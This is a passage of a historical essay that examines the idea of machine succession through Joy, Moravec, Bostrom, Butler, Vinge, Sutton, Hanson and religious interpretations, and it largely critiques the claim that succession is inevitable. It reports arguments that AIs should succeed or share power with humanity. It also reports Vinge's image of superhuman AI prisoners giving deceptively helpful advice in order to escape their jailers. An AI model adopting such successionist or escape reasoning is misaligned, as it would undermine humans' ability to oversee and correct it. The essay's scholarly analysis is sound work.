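Joy found Moravec's *Robot* at about the same time and thought it surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument. He quotes its account of how placental mammals from the north crossed into South America when the isthmus of Panama rose. They took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials, because their bodies and nervous systems worked slightly better. Moravec argues that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, as robot companies competed for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live.

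Joy also quotes Moravec's plan to support people "in high style" by taxing the robots, and calls it a textbook dystopia. He reports Moravec's view that the robots will eventually succeed us, and concludes that "humans clearly face extinction". Moravec would accept that the robots will succeed us, but reply that Joy's conclusion overlooks that they are our descendants. Joy disputes this later, when he discusses uploading. He expects a robot's existence to be so unlike ours that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He offers little argument for this, but Moravec had offered little for the opposite view beyond calling the robots "children".

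The marsupials fared better than either man suggests. The ancestors of the Virginia opossum crossed the isthmus northward, and opossums now live as far north as Canada. They spread by eating almost anything, which fits Fernhout's point that a species need not be clever to last.

Joy introduces Dyson's suspicion that nature is on the side of the machines with the words "George Dyson warns", and adds that Moravec agrees. Joy presents both as warning of the same danger, but their predictions differed. Dyson, though somewhat uneasy, expected an intelligence to emerge from a network of computers and people, whereas Moravec expected robots to outcompete us.

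Joy also cites Clarke and Freeman Dyson, but on weapons. Clarke had heard the discussions about President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles, and he thought a complete defence might be possible in a century or so but would produce, as a by-product, weapons far worse than missiles. Joy cites the reprint of this remark in *Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds!* The same collection contains "The Obsolescence of Man", in which Clarke accepted the outcome Joy was trying to prevent, but Joy doesn't mention this. Dyson, who had cheerfully predicted trees growing on comets, appears as a physicist who had felt the "glitter" of nuclear weapons and who said that the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

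### The case for relinquishment

Joy accepts the futurists' forecasts almost entirely. Until 1999 he expected the growth of computing power to run into physical limits around 2010. Progress in building circuits from single molecules changed his mind, and he came to expect that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". A millionfold gain over thirty years is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months.

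Joy worries about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (molecular-scale engineering) because products of all three could copy themselves. He writes that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and large installations, and governments mostly built them in secret. The new technologies would require mainly knowledge, and companies were developing them for profit. He therefore expects small groups, or even individuals, to become capable of destruction on a scale that only states had managed before.

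Joy considers two ways to escape the danger and rejects both. People could leave the Earth, but most would have to stay behind, and the emigrants might take their problems with them. Or they could build defences, such as the artificial immune system that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler proposed for the whole biosphere, but that system might attack the biosphere. Joy instead proposes relinquishment, which means limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His proposal is far milder than Cellarius's demand that every machine be destroyed, and he insists that he is no Luddite.

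Joy's best precedent is the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by the 1972 and 1993 conventions on biological and chemical weapons. He admits that the comparison is imperfect. Far more people would buy a cleaning robot than a biological weapon, and inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories without revealing their secrets. The precedent is also weaker because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention but secretly kept making biological weapons on a large scale. Joy also asks scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who break it.

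Joy and Moravec disagree mainly about whether such an agreement is possible. Moravec had dismissed it in the 1970s. Joy thinks an arms race is perhaps the greatest risk, because races are so hard to stop once they begin, but he thinks people might avoid one, whereas Moravec treats racing as the normal condition of civilisation.

Joy had spent his career trying to make software reliable, and he concludes that machines meant to replace us will probably turn out worse than their designers hope. The same experience might also suggest that nobody will get such machines to work by 2030. He doesn't address this possibility because, like Moravec and Kurzweil, he treats a forecast of computing power as a forecast of minds.

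Joy quotes a passage from Drexler that contains a better argument against the futurists. Drexler imagined tiny self-copying machines that spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust. He wrote that they might be "superior" in an evolutionary sense without being valuable. These machines would also win the competition, so anyone who welcomes machine succession because the machines will win has to explain why winning matters.

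### Replies to Joy

Within weeks, John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. Both groups looked only at the technology. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and arms treaties then slowed nuclear development to a crawl. Brown and Duguid saw the same thing happening to genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable a year earlier and now faced boycotts in rich countries and protests over patents in poor ones.

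Brown and Duguid also complained that futurologists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. Joy, for example, had moved from a small protein fragment that copies itself to a species of robots. Drexler had worked with Brown and Duguid at Xerox's research centre, where simulations showed that molecular machines were possible in theory, but nobody knew how to get from the simulations to a working device.

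The reply applies to Moravec and Kurzweil at least as well as to Joy. If neighbours and regulators can stall a technology that governments and industry both wanted, growth in computing power does not by itself determine what people will do with it. Brown and Duguid are less convincing when they say that warnings by Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells helped to prevent the disasters they predicted. They offer no evidence that Malthus's warnings prevented a famine. The claim also supports Joy, since it implies that alarm is useful, and Brown and Duguid end by thanking him for raising it.

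Their argument about robots has aged worst. They claimed that robots could not learn in any significant way and so would lack common sense for a long time. Within about fifteen years, programs that learned from examples were beating older methods at recognising speech and objects.

Other critics thought Joy's proposal unworkable. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) summarizes their objections that bans are unrealistic, would deprive us of great benefits, and might increase the danger by driving research underground or to less cautious countries. Moravec had made essentially the last objection in 1978. Brown and Duguid, by contrast, expected society to impose controls as a matter of course. If they were right about nuclear power, "unrealistic" is too strong.

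### Bostrom's ancestry

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the movement academically respectable, and a history linking it to respected earlier works and thinkers served that purpose. His history starts with the Epic of Gilgamesh and continues through the alchemists, Renaissance humanism, Francis Bacon and the Enlightenment to Darwin. Its account of the twentieth century begins with J. B. S. Haldane's *Daedalus*, which he says set off a chain of discussions that included Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, the works of Olaf Stapledon and Bertrand Russell's gloomier *Icarus*.

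Of the four forerunners, therefore, only Bernal has a secure place in the story. Bostrom describes him as speculating about space colonies, bionic implants and mental improvement through social science and psychology. He leaves out the compound minds, the abandonment of the body and the suggestion that altered humans might reduce the number of unaltered ones. Bostrom thus presents Bernal as a forerunner of people who want better bodies, not of machine succession.

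Bostrom mentions Clarke only in lists of science-fiction authors. He writes that the idea of human-like automata moved from "the kindergarten of mythology" to the school of science fiction and finally to the college of technological prediction. That scheme would place Clarke with science fiction, although Clarke had published "The Obsolescence of Man" as a prediction in 1962. The original version does not cite Butler, Jastrow or either Dyson in its notes or bibliography. Butler's absence is the most surprising, because Bostrom discusses Turing's 1950 paper, which lists Butler in its bibliography. Bostrom traces a separate line of thought about computers from John von Neumann through I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge. He connects Frank Tipler to the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and dismisses their version of the singularity as a marriage between mysticism and science.

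Bostrom is careful about influence in some places and looser in others. He declines to claim Nietzsche as an ancestor, though the superman looks like an obvious one, because Nietzsche had personal growth in mind and not technology. But he writes that Robert Ettinger, the founder of the movement to freeze the dead, continued "the tradition started by Haldane and Bernal" in a book of 1972, and his only reference for this is the book itself. Ettinger's subject was similar to theirs, but by calling this a tradition, Bostrom treats the similarity as influence.

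Small errors also matter more in an ordered list. In the original article, Bostrom dated the word "transhumanism" to a 1927 book by the biologist Julian Huxley, which he quoted secondhand. That date made the word older than Bernal's essay. In the 2011 reprint, Bostrom changed the source to a 1957 book, which put the movement's name almost thirty years after the essay.

Kurzweil ends his line with an inevitable event, but Bostrom writes that we do not know what will happen. He lists Joy beside Moravec and Kurzweil as contributing to the same academic discussion. He also ranks superintelligent machines among the worst existential risks, which he defines as threats that would destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically curtail its potential. Joy was worried about our species, but under Bostrom's definition a universe full of Moravec's robots might not count as a catastrophe,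 because the robots would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth.

### Butler as a prophet of doom

According to TechSpot, Butler's 1863 letter resurfaced after Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy posted it on 8 January 2025, marvelling that "the question of pausing or stopping AI is over 161 years old". An Ars Technica article followed, and the website Creative Collaboration reposted it three days later as *161 years ago, a New Zealand sheep farmer predicted AI doom* (2025). The article credits Butler with anticipating machine consciousness, self-replication and the loss of human control. IFLScience called him a visionary of "unnerving accuracy", while noting that *Erewhon* is satirical.

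Wildeford restores Butler's call for action as the point of the letter, where Dyson's reviewers had quoted only the awe and the fear. But "doom" is a poor summary, because Butler expects machines to keep us as contented pets. The argument about machine consciousness comes from his novel nine years later, not from the letter. Calling the letter accurate also assumes, as praise for his foresight did in the 1990s, that Butler was making a forecast.

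### Moravec's heirs

People who would welcome machine succession, a position now often called AI successionism, have mostly left citing Butler to their opponents and draw on Moravec instead. One of them is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a founder of reinforcement learning (training programs by reward) who received the Turing Award in 2025. In his lecture slides *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton uses a 1998 chart by Moravec that shows the computing power $1,000 buys doubling every eighteen months. He doesn't mention Moravec elsewhere in the slides or name any of the four earlier forerunners, though he presents the history of life from the Big Bang to superintelligence much as Kurzweil had, dividing it into an age of replicators and an age of design.

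In the slides, Sutton gives human-level AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 10 per cent chance of never arriving. He thinks economic incentives will push towards it and that there are too many independent actors for anyone to forbid it. As an example of a trend, he extended the progress of Go programs and predicted a computer world champion in 2025, but a program beat the leading human players in 2016 and 2017, which shows how rough such projections are.

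Sutton's moral argument concerns slavery. He defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop without coercion, and he warns that superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent adversaries. He recommends sharing power instead, which for humans begins with losing their "sense of entitlement". Moravec had already proposed building robots that want to obey, which would not be slaves by Sutton's definition. Sutton's warning therefore applies only if people build machines whose aims conflict with their own. Sharing power is also an odd remedy, because Sutton describes these beings as inevitably much more powerful than we are, and it is unclear what would oblige them to share it.

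Sutton has since put the case more strongly. In *The future of AI* (2026), a talk in Los Angeles, he presents AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step" and urges people to meet it with courage and pride. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports him suggesting that AIs might assert their place as our "successors". He compares AIs to children in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which summarizes a 2025 article. That article also describes the views of Google's co-founder Larry Page, and it calls the position niche but says that it has influential believers. Moravec compared AIs to children before Sutton did, whether or not Sutton got the idea from him, and Joy's objection to the comparison still stands.

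The podcaster Daniel Faggella has interviewed Sutton for a series on what he calls a "worthy successor" to humanity. Moravec used the same phrase in his 1993 abstract. Faggella doesn't credit Moravec when describing the series in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, but the phrase is ordinary enough that he could have come up with it independently.

The economist Robin Hanson's debt to Moravec is easier to see. He called his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, and in the mid-1990s he was a regular on the Extropians' mailing list, where people discussed futures like Moravec's. The title repeats Moravec's phrase, though it doesn't show whether Hanson credits him in the essay. Hanson argues that we should free our "artificial descendants" to choose what they become. He opens by regretting that fear has held back nuclear energy, genetic engineering and much else,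 and is thankful that people feared computers less. Brown and Duguid had used nuclear power to reassure readers that society can restrain a technology. Hanson agrees that the restraint worked but deplores it. He therefore has reason to think that people could hold back AI too, and he urges them not to.

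## How citing forerunners made succession seem inevitable

Hanson thinks people could hold AI back and argues that they shouldn't. In the 1990s, writers on machine succession more often argued that nobody could. Their inevitability claim, that machine succession will come whatever people decide, barring catastrophe, has three premises. The first is that machines evolve, because they vary and people keep some designs and scrap others. The second is that machines improve much faster than living things. The third is that no one can stop the process. Without the third premise, the first two show only that machines might overtake us.

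### What a forerunner's name supports

Citing Butler adds a little support to the premise that machines evolve, because he worked out the comparison at length. He also noticed in 1863 that machines had changed faster than any plant or animal, though Kurzweil's chart of computers shows this far better. Butler had no evidence about whether anyone could stop machines from evolving, since nobody had tried.

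Citing Samuel Butler probably does more than citing any other forerunner to make people believe that nobody can stop machines from succeeding humans. Readers who learn that he foresaw self-regulating machines, and can see that they now exist, will tend to trust the rest of his forecast. But being right about those machines doesn't show that succession can't be prevented.

A futurist could reply that Butler demanded the destruction of every machine, that nobody obeyed, and that machines went on improving for another 130 years. This is only weak evidence that people don't stop technologies, because few people in those years thought machines might replace them, so most saw no reason to stop.

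When The Press reprinted Butler's letter in 1935, the newspaper introduced it as the first appearance of ideas that he developed more fully in *Erewhon*, so readers could take it as an early draft of a novel. It came to look like a prophecy once people had computers and wondered what they might become. Citing the letter as support for their expectations is partly circular, because those expectations made it look like a prophecy.

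### Four witnesses or one

Butler, Bernal, Clarke and Jastrow seem to have reached similar conclusions over more than a century. Their agreement is impressive if each reached his conclusion independently, and some invented numbers show how much that matters. Suppose the odds of machine succession are 1 to 20, a chance of about 5 per cent, and each independent prediction of it triples the odds. Four independent predictions multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, raising them to 81 to 20, a chance of about 80 per cent. But if three of the writers copied the fourth, the four together only triple the odds, to 3 to 20, a chance of about 13 per cent.

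The real writers fall somewhere between these cases. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, Haldane asked whether Butler was right in his "even more horrible vision", in which man becomes a parasite of machinery and finally loses his mastery of the planet. Bernal's essay followed in the same series of short books, so he had probably met Butler's idea, at least second hand. Clarke admired Bernal, but Taylor and Dorin trace his praise to a collection published in 1999, long after Clarke had made his own prediction. If the first writer tripled the odds and the three later writers each raised them by only a fifth, all four together would multiply the odds by about five.

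It can be very hard to find out whether one writer copied another. In 1879 the novelist George Eliot published a short dialogue, "Shadows of the Coming Race", whose narrator expects machines to repair and reproduce themselves and eventually supersede us. Butler thought she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. Scholars have their letters and notebooks, and those of people around them, but still cannot tell whether she had Butler in mind. *Babbage Meets Darwin* gives the evidence on both sides. Eliot could easily have reached the idea by herself, since she had read the *Origin of Species* within days of its publication, knew Darwin and the philosopher Herbert Spencer, and lived with George Henry Lewes, who was writing about whether animals are machines. But the book that contains the dialogue borrows freely from other writers, and her title refers to Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race*. Many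 readers had taken *Erewhon*, which first appeared anonymously, for a sequel to that novel, and its sales fell by 90 per cent when they learned that Butler had written it.

Asked where these ideas came from, Eliot's narrator answers that they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs". Writers who never read one another may agree in this way because they are responding to the same things, which for Butler and Eliot were Darwin's book and the factories around them. Their agreement shows what those things suggested to clever people in the 1860s and 1870s, but it isn't much evidence about the distant future.

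This also casts doubt on the assumption that each writer triples the odds. That assumption implies that Butler was three times as likely to write his letter if machines were going to replace us as he was if they weren't. But steam engines looked the same in 1863 either way, so the true multiplier is probably close to 1. Four independent writers with a multiplier of 1 leave the odds unchanged. A writer who gives a good argument can deserve more weight, but then readers can examine the argument itself and don't need to count how many people agreed with it.

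### The writers nobody cites

Any list of forerunners also depends on whom it leaves out. Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, was a young fellow at Cambridge when he described a learning machine to a discussion club in about 1867. His paper, "Ye Machine", gives the machine a brain made of wheels. When two wheels turn together, the machine links them with a band, which tightens each time they do so again, and so it learns to associate things that happen together. Marshall added that such machines might make slightly varied copies of themselves, and that those best at finding fuel would last longest, so natural selection would operate among them.

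Marshall's paper stayed unpublished until 1994, so Moravec and Kurzweil could not have cited it in their books of 1988 and 1990, and the other forerunners could not have copied it. His main sources were psychology, Spencer's account of evolution and Babbage's calculating machines. He is therefore a better candidate for an independent source than later writers who might have read Butler, but he supports only the premise that machines could evolve. He thought a very powerful machine might discover laws that we have not, and might dig its own coal in places where nobody had heard of coal. He also suggested that natural selection could give machines sympathy and a moral character. He was asking how much of the mind is mechanical, and he did not forecast that machines would replace us.

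Eliot was famous and in print, so any of the futurists could have cited her. Moravec, Kurzweil and George Dyson are not known to have done so, though the index of Dyson's book would need checking. Her narrator expects machines to put unskilled workers out of work first and the most gifted people later, and expects human bodies to become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" as people rely on machines. The narrator's friend Trost, who believes that ours will one day be the best of all possible worlds, tries to cheer the narrator up.

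Eliot's strangest suggestion is that the successors would be unconscious. In the dialogue, consciousness may be an "idle parasite" that a more efficient being would do without. The narrator imagines a planet full of machines making changes as delicate as human language, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". This would have been awkward for Moravec, who offers the consolation that the robots will be our children. If Eliot's narrator were right, no conscious being would inherit the Earth. Moravec and Kurzweil do discuss consciousness, but neither could have cited Eliot as a forerunner without raising this possibility beside his own forecast. Her narrator is also fictional, like Butler's professor, so the narrator's views can't simply be taken as hers.

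Writers who doubted the idea are even less likely to appear on such lists. In 1891 the American author Wilford Hall used machines to argue for divine creation. He seems to have accepted that a machine might reproduce itself, but he thought no inventor would expect one to produce something more complex than itself. John von Neumann later showed that a machine could do this in principle, so Hall was wrong. But a fair count of who guessed the future correctly would have to include people who guessed differently, and they are hard to find because most people who didn't expect machines to replace us had no reason to write about it.

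The invented numbers can illustrate the effect of this omission. Suppose one writer in seven would predict machine succession if it were coming, and one in 21 if it weren't. Each prediction then triples the odds, as before, and each writer who considers the future of machines without predicting succession multiplies them by 0.9. Four independent predictions still multiply the odds by 81, but if sixteen other writers considered the question and didn't predict succession, the combined multiplier falls to about 15.

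Taylor and Dorin surveyed earlier writers more broadly than any of the futurists did, and their survey partly supports the claim of inevitability. They found that most of the writers who imagined evolving machines thought the process inevitable, and that only Čapek engages much with human control over how the machines reproduce. But they searched for people who wrote about self-reproducing, evolving machines, so writers who thought such machines unlikely had little chance of being included. They searched mainly in English, and they note that the writers they found were mostly young white men, which may have made the survey gloomier. Several of the works are also magazine stories, which are hard to sell if people notice the danger and quietly prevent it.

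Counting all such stories as predictions of machine succession means ignoring their endings, which vary a good deal. In Joseph Kelleam's *Rust* (1939), robots outlive humanity but corrode without being able to build more of their kind. In John W. Campbell's *The Machine* (1935), a machine looks after a people until they grow stupid and worship it, then leaves so that they can learn to live by themselves again.

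### Who does the selecting

Evolutionary framing supports the inevitability claim more subtly, by making the rise of machines look like natural history, which nobody decides. But even in Butler's 1863 letter, people do the selecting, as farmers, manufacturers and shipowners choose what to buy.

The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald argued in the supplement of *Scientific American* that machines and organisms both evolve towards a more efficient use of energy. *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports only one later reference to his article, a 1910 editorial in *Century Path*, an American Theosophist newsletter. The editorial criticised such comparisons on the grounds that technology requires conscious human selection. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed this argument, though it is better than many that made it into histories of the subject.

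A futurist can correctly reply that many separate decisions may add up to something nobody chose and nobody can easily undo, and this is the best reason to take evolutionary framing seriously. No commuter chooses a traffic jam, for example, but a city can still reduce traffic by charging drivers or building a railway, because it can change the conditions under which commuters make their choices. Redirecting many small decisions can be difficult, but nothing in the theory of evolution makes it impossible.

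Butler and Čapek both imagined people who still had decisions to make about their machines, though neither made control look easy or pleasant. Butler's Erewhonians banned their machines but fought a civil war over it. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the robots cannot make more of themselves without a secret formula that the factory's managers keep in a safe. When the robots surround the factory, the formula is all the managers have to bargain with, but someone has already burned it.

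Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) shows how the word "evolution" can hide such decisions. Humans and intelligent machines are living together peacefully when aliens invade, and the machines design better and better machines to fight back. One of the last two humans consoles the other by saying that this is not the end of evolution, because "The children of men still live—the machines will go on." The last machine defeats the aliens, but it is the only survivor on Earth. The humans have lost a war, and calling their replacement evolution makes the loss easier to bear. Campbell wrote the story 56 years before Moravec's *Mind Children*, though nothing shows that Moravec had read it.

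### Vinge's argument from competition

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, argued, without relying on the usual forerunners, that machine succession was nearly inevitable. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He borrowed the term "singularity" for the point beyond which our models of the future stop working.

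Vinge first considers the possibility that "maybe it won't happen at all". Some researchers thought that single neurons did far more computing than most people assumed. If so, the computers of 1992 could have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Vinge thought hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complicated design work. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up. He thought people would probably look back on this as a golden age.

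Vinge argues that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because every advance in automation gives such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thinks progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were terrified of it. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he still thought there were very good arguments that banning kinds of research was futile.

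Vinge's argument doesn't depend on machines varying, reproducing or descending from one another, and it would apply equally well to a new weapon. Like Moravec's similar argument of 1978, it gives a good reason to doubt that one country could stop alone, but it fails if the competitors can make a binding agreement. Vinge supposes that the governments are afraid, but he doesn't explain why they could never make such an agreement.

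Vinge uses competition more effectively to argue against attempts to control superhuman machines. He asks readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly. A minute for the jailers would be nearly two years for the prisoners, who could easily think of helpful advice that would also set them free. Engineers could instead build obedience into the machines, but Vinge thinks that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would prefer more dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for Moravec's plan to let humanity retire on the earnings of tame robots, because the companies with the tamest robots would tend to lose business.

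Even so, Vinge doesn't treat people as helpless. He calls the Singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness, but adds that "we are the initiators". He compares it to an avalanche, which a small push can start and perhaps steer, although it may not be clear which way to push. He hopes that people can use computers to amplify their own intelligence and become their own successors, but he is not sure that this would be safer, because evolution gave people a deadly attitude to competition and a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human.

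Vinge lists thirty sources, none by Butler, Bernal, Clarke or Jastrow. Nine are works of fiction, two of them his own. He takes the word "singularity" from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with von Neumann, and the idea of runaway growth in intelligence from I. J. Good. Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* supplies a law against building a machine like the human mind. Herbert calls the revolt behind that law the Butlerian Jihad, which looks like a reference to Samuel Butler, but Vinge doesn't mention the name.

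Vinge is unusually careful with his forerunners. He notes that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds, and that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences of his own idea. He also reports the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Butler's admirers treat early predictions as evidence for machine succession, but Platt's remark shows that a record of failed forecasts can also be evidence against it. Good, for example, had thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

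Vinge shares some sources with the other futurists. He cites Moravec's *Mind Children* for the trend in computer hardware, two works by Freeman Dyson, and *Star Maker* by Stapledon, who had acknowledged Bernal. He also cites Cairns-Smith's theory that life began with crystals, but as a precedent for people gradually merging with machines, whereas Moravec had used it as a precedent for machines taking over. Moravec in turn posted a version of Vinge's paper, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), among the web pages for his own book *Robot*. The two men's views are therefore only partly independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they were right.

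### Religious explanations

Some scholars think people found inevitability convincing because it was already familiar from religion. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian of technology David Noble traces a Christian hope of recovering humanity's lost perfection through useful inventions. According to The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, an essay that quotes the book at length, he follows this hope from about the year 1000 through Francis Bacon to the space programme and artificial intelligence. Noble held that technology and religion are "merged, and always have been", and meant this literally. In his chapter on AI, he argues that researchers including Moravec and Marvin Minsky often pursued a disembodied mind as a step towards personal immortality. He also warns that such hopes have made technologists careless about the harm their work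 may do.

Reviewers doubted how much this explains. In Trust's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan* praised the history but said that Noble "sometimes strains to fit it all into his grand pattern". Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"* suggested that he had the order wrong. In its account, people wanted better technology anyway, and in a Christian society they showed that true religion supported it to avoid suspicion of worldliness or magic. The same explanation may fit some citations of forerunners. Moravec had his argument from computing power before he had Cairns-Smith's theory to support it, and a respected forerunner can make an unfamiliar proposal look less eccentric.

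Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes a more specific comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds that popular books on robotics share three features with early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Believers felt alienated in the present world, expected a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies to live in there. The robotics books complain about the limits of the body and promise a virtual world where people will live as immortal software. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) adds that the believers thought God had ordained these changes, while Moravec and Kurzweil expect evolution and technical progress to bring them about just as surely.

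Even the order of events is similar. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, compare the thousand-year reign of Jesus on Earth, which comes before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem, with the belief that technology will create an earthly paradise before it overthrows biological life. Moravec's forecast fits this closely, since humans first enjoy a comfortable retirement and then minds spread across the universe.

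Geraci uses Japan to show that people can welcome robots without believing that machines will inevitably succeed humans. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate the emperor's accession. Shinto finds spiritual power in both natural and manufactured things, so a robot can have a place in the sacred order without taking over the universe. The contrast suggests that the idea of inevitable succession comes from the culture around the robots, though Japan differs from the United States in many other ways that might also affect how people see them.

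The religious comparison doesn't show that the forecasts are false, and Geraci says that his analysis holds whether or not they come true. The comparison fits some futurists much better than others. Kurzweil gives dates, promises immortality and calls his work a spiritual quest, while George Dyson gives no dates and doesn't promise anyone a new body. Vinge expects a sudden end to the human era, but he thinks it could be "pretty bad".

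Geraci's account helps explain why an inevitable future appealed to readers, but it does less to explain why anyone cited Butler. Geraci and Robinson begin their own list of early claims with the engineer Vannevar Bush, Good and Ulam, and name neither Butler nor Bernal. They also introduce an essay by Syed Mustafa Ali, who criticises Geraci for leaving out the history and politics of race and colonialism. Historians of machine succession must therefore choose whom to include, just as the futurists did. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) still uses Geraci's work to discuss the similar hopes of Moravec's and Kurzweil's present-day successors.

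### The case without forerunners

The futurists have a good defence against most of this criticism. They can say that their case rests on trends and incentives, and that Butler and the others are only illustrations. Vinge's argument from competition would be just as strong or weak, and Kurzweil's chart would have the same slope, if Butler had never written about machines.

Moravec's synopsis of *Robot* gives a complete argument for inevitability without naming a forerunner. Moravec reasons that intelligent machines are more like airplanes than like radio, because engineers can imitate brains as they could imitate birds, whereas nothing in nature showed that radio would work. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks such machines are impossible. He also reports that since *Mind Children*, machines with about a hundred times more computing power had beaten the world chess champion, driven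 vans across thousands of miles of public roads and proved theorems that mathematicians had attempted for half a century. His own trend had held for ten years, which is much better evidence for his forecast than a quotation from 1863.

This defence works less well for George Dyson, who took his title from Butler and needed Butler's later biology to argue that nature has a mind of its own. It also doesn't cover how publishers and reviewers presented the books, because they often treated the old prediction itself as the remarkable thing. The evolutionary framing would also remain without the forerunners. The phrase "a rapid evolution of machine intelligence is underway", from Moravec's synopsis, is a natural way to describe the work of many engineers, but it doesn't mention them.

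The defence also changes the original claim. Moravec expects intelligent robots mainly because each improvement will profit somebody. This is a forecast about what people will want, and it may well be right. But machine succession would then result from people's decisions rather than happen regardless of them.
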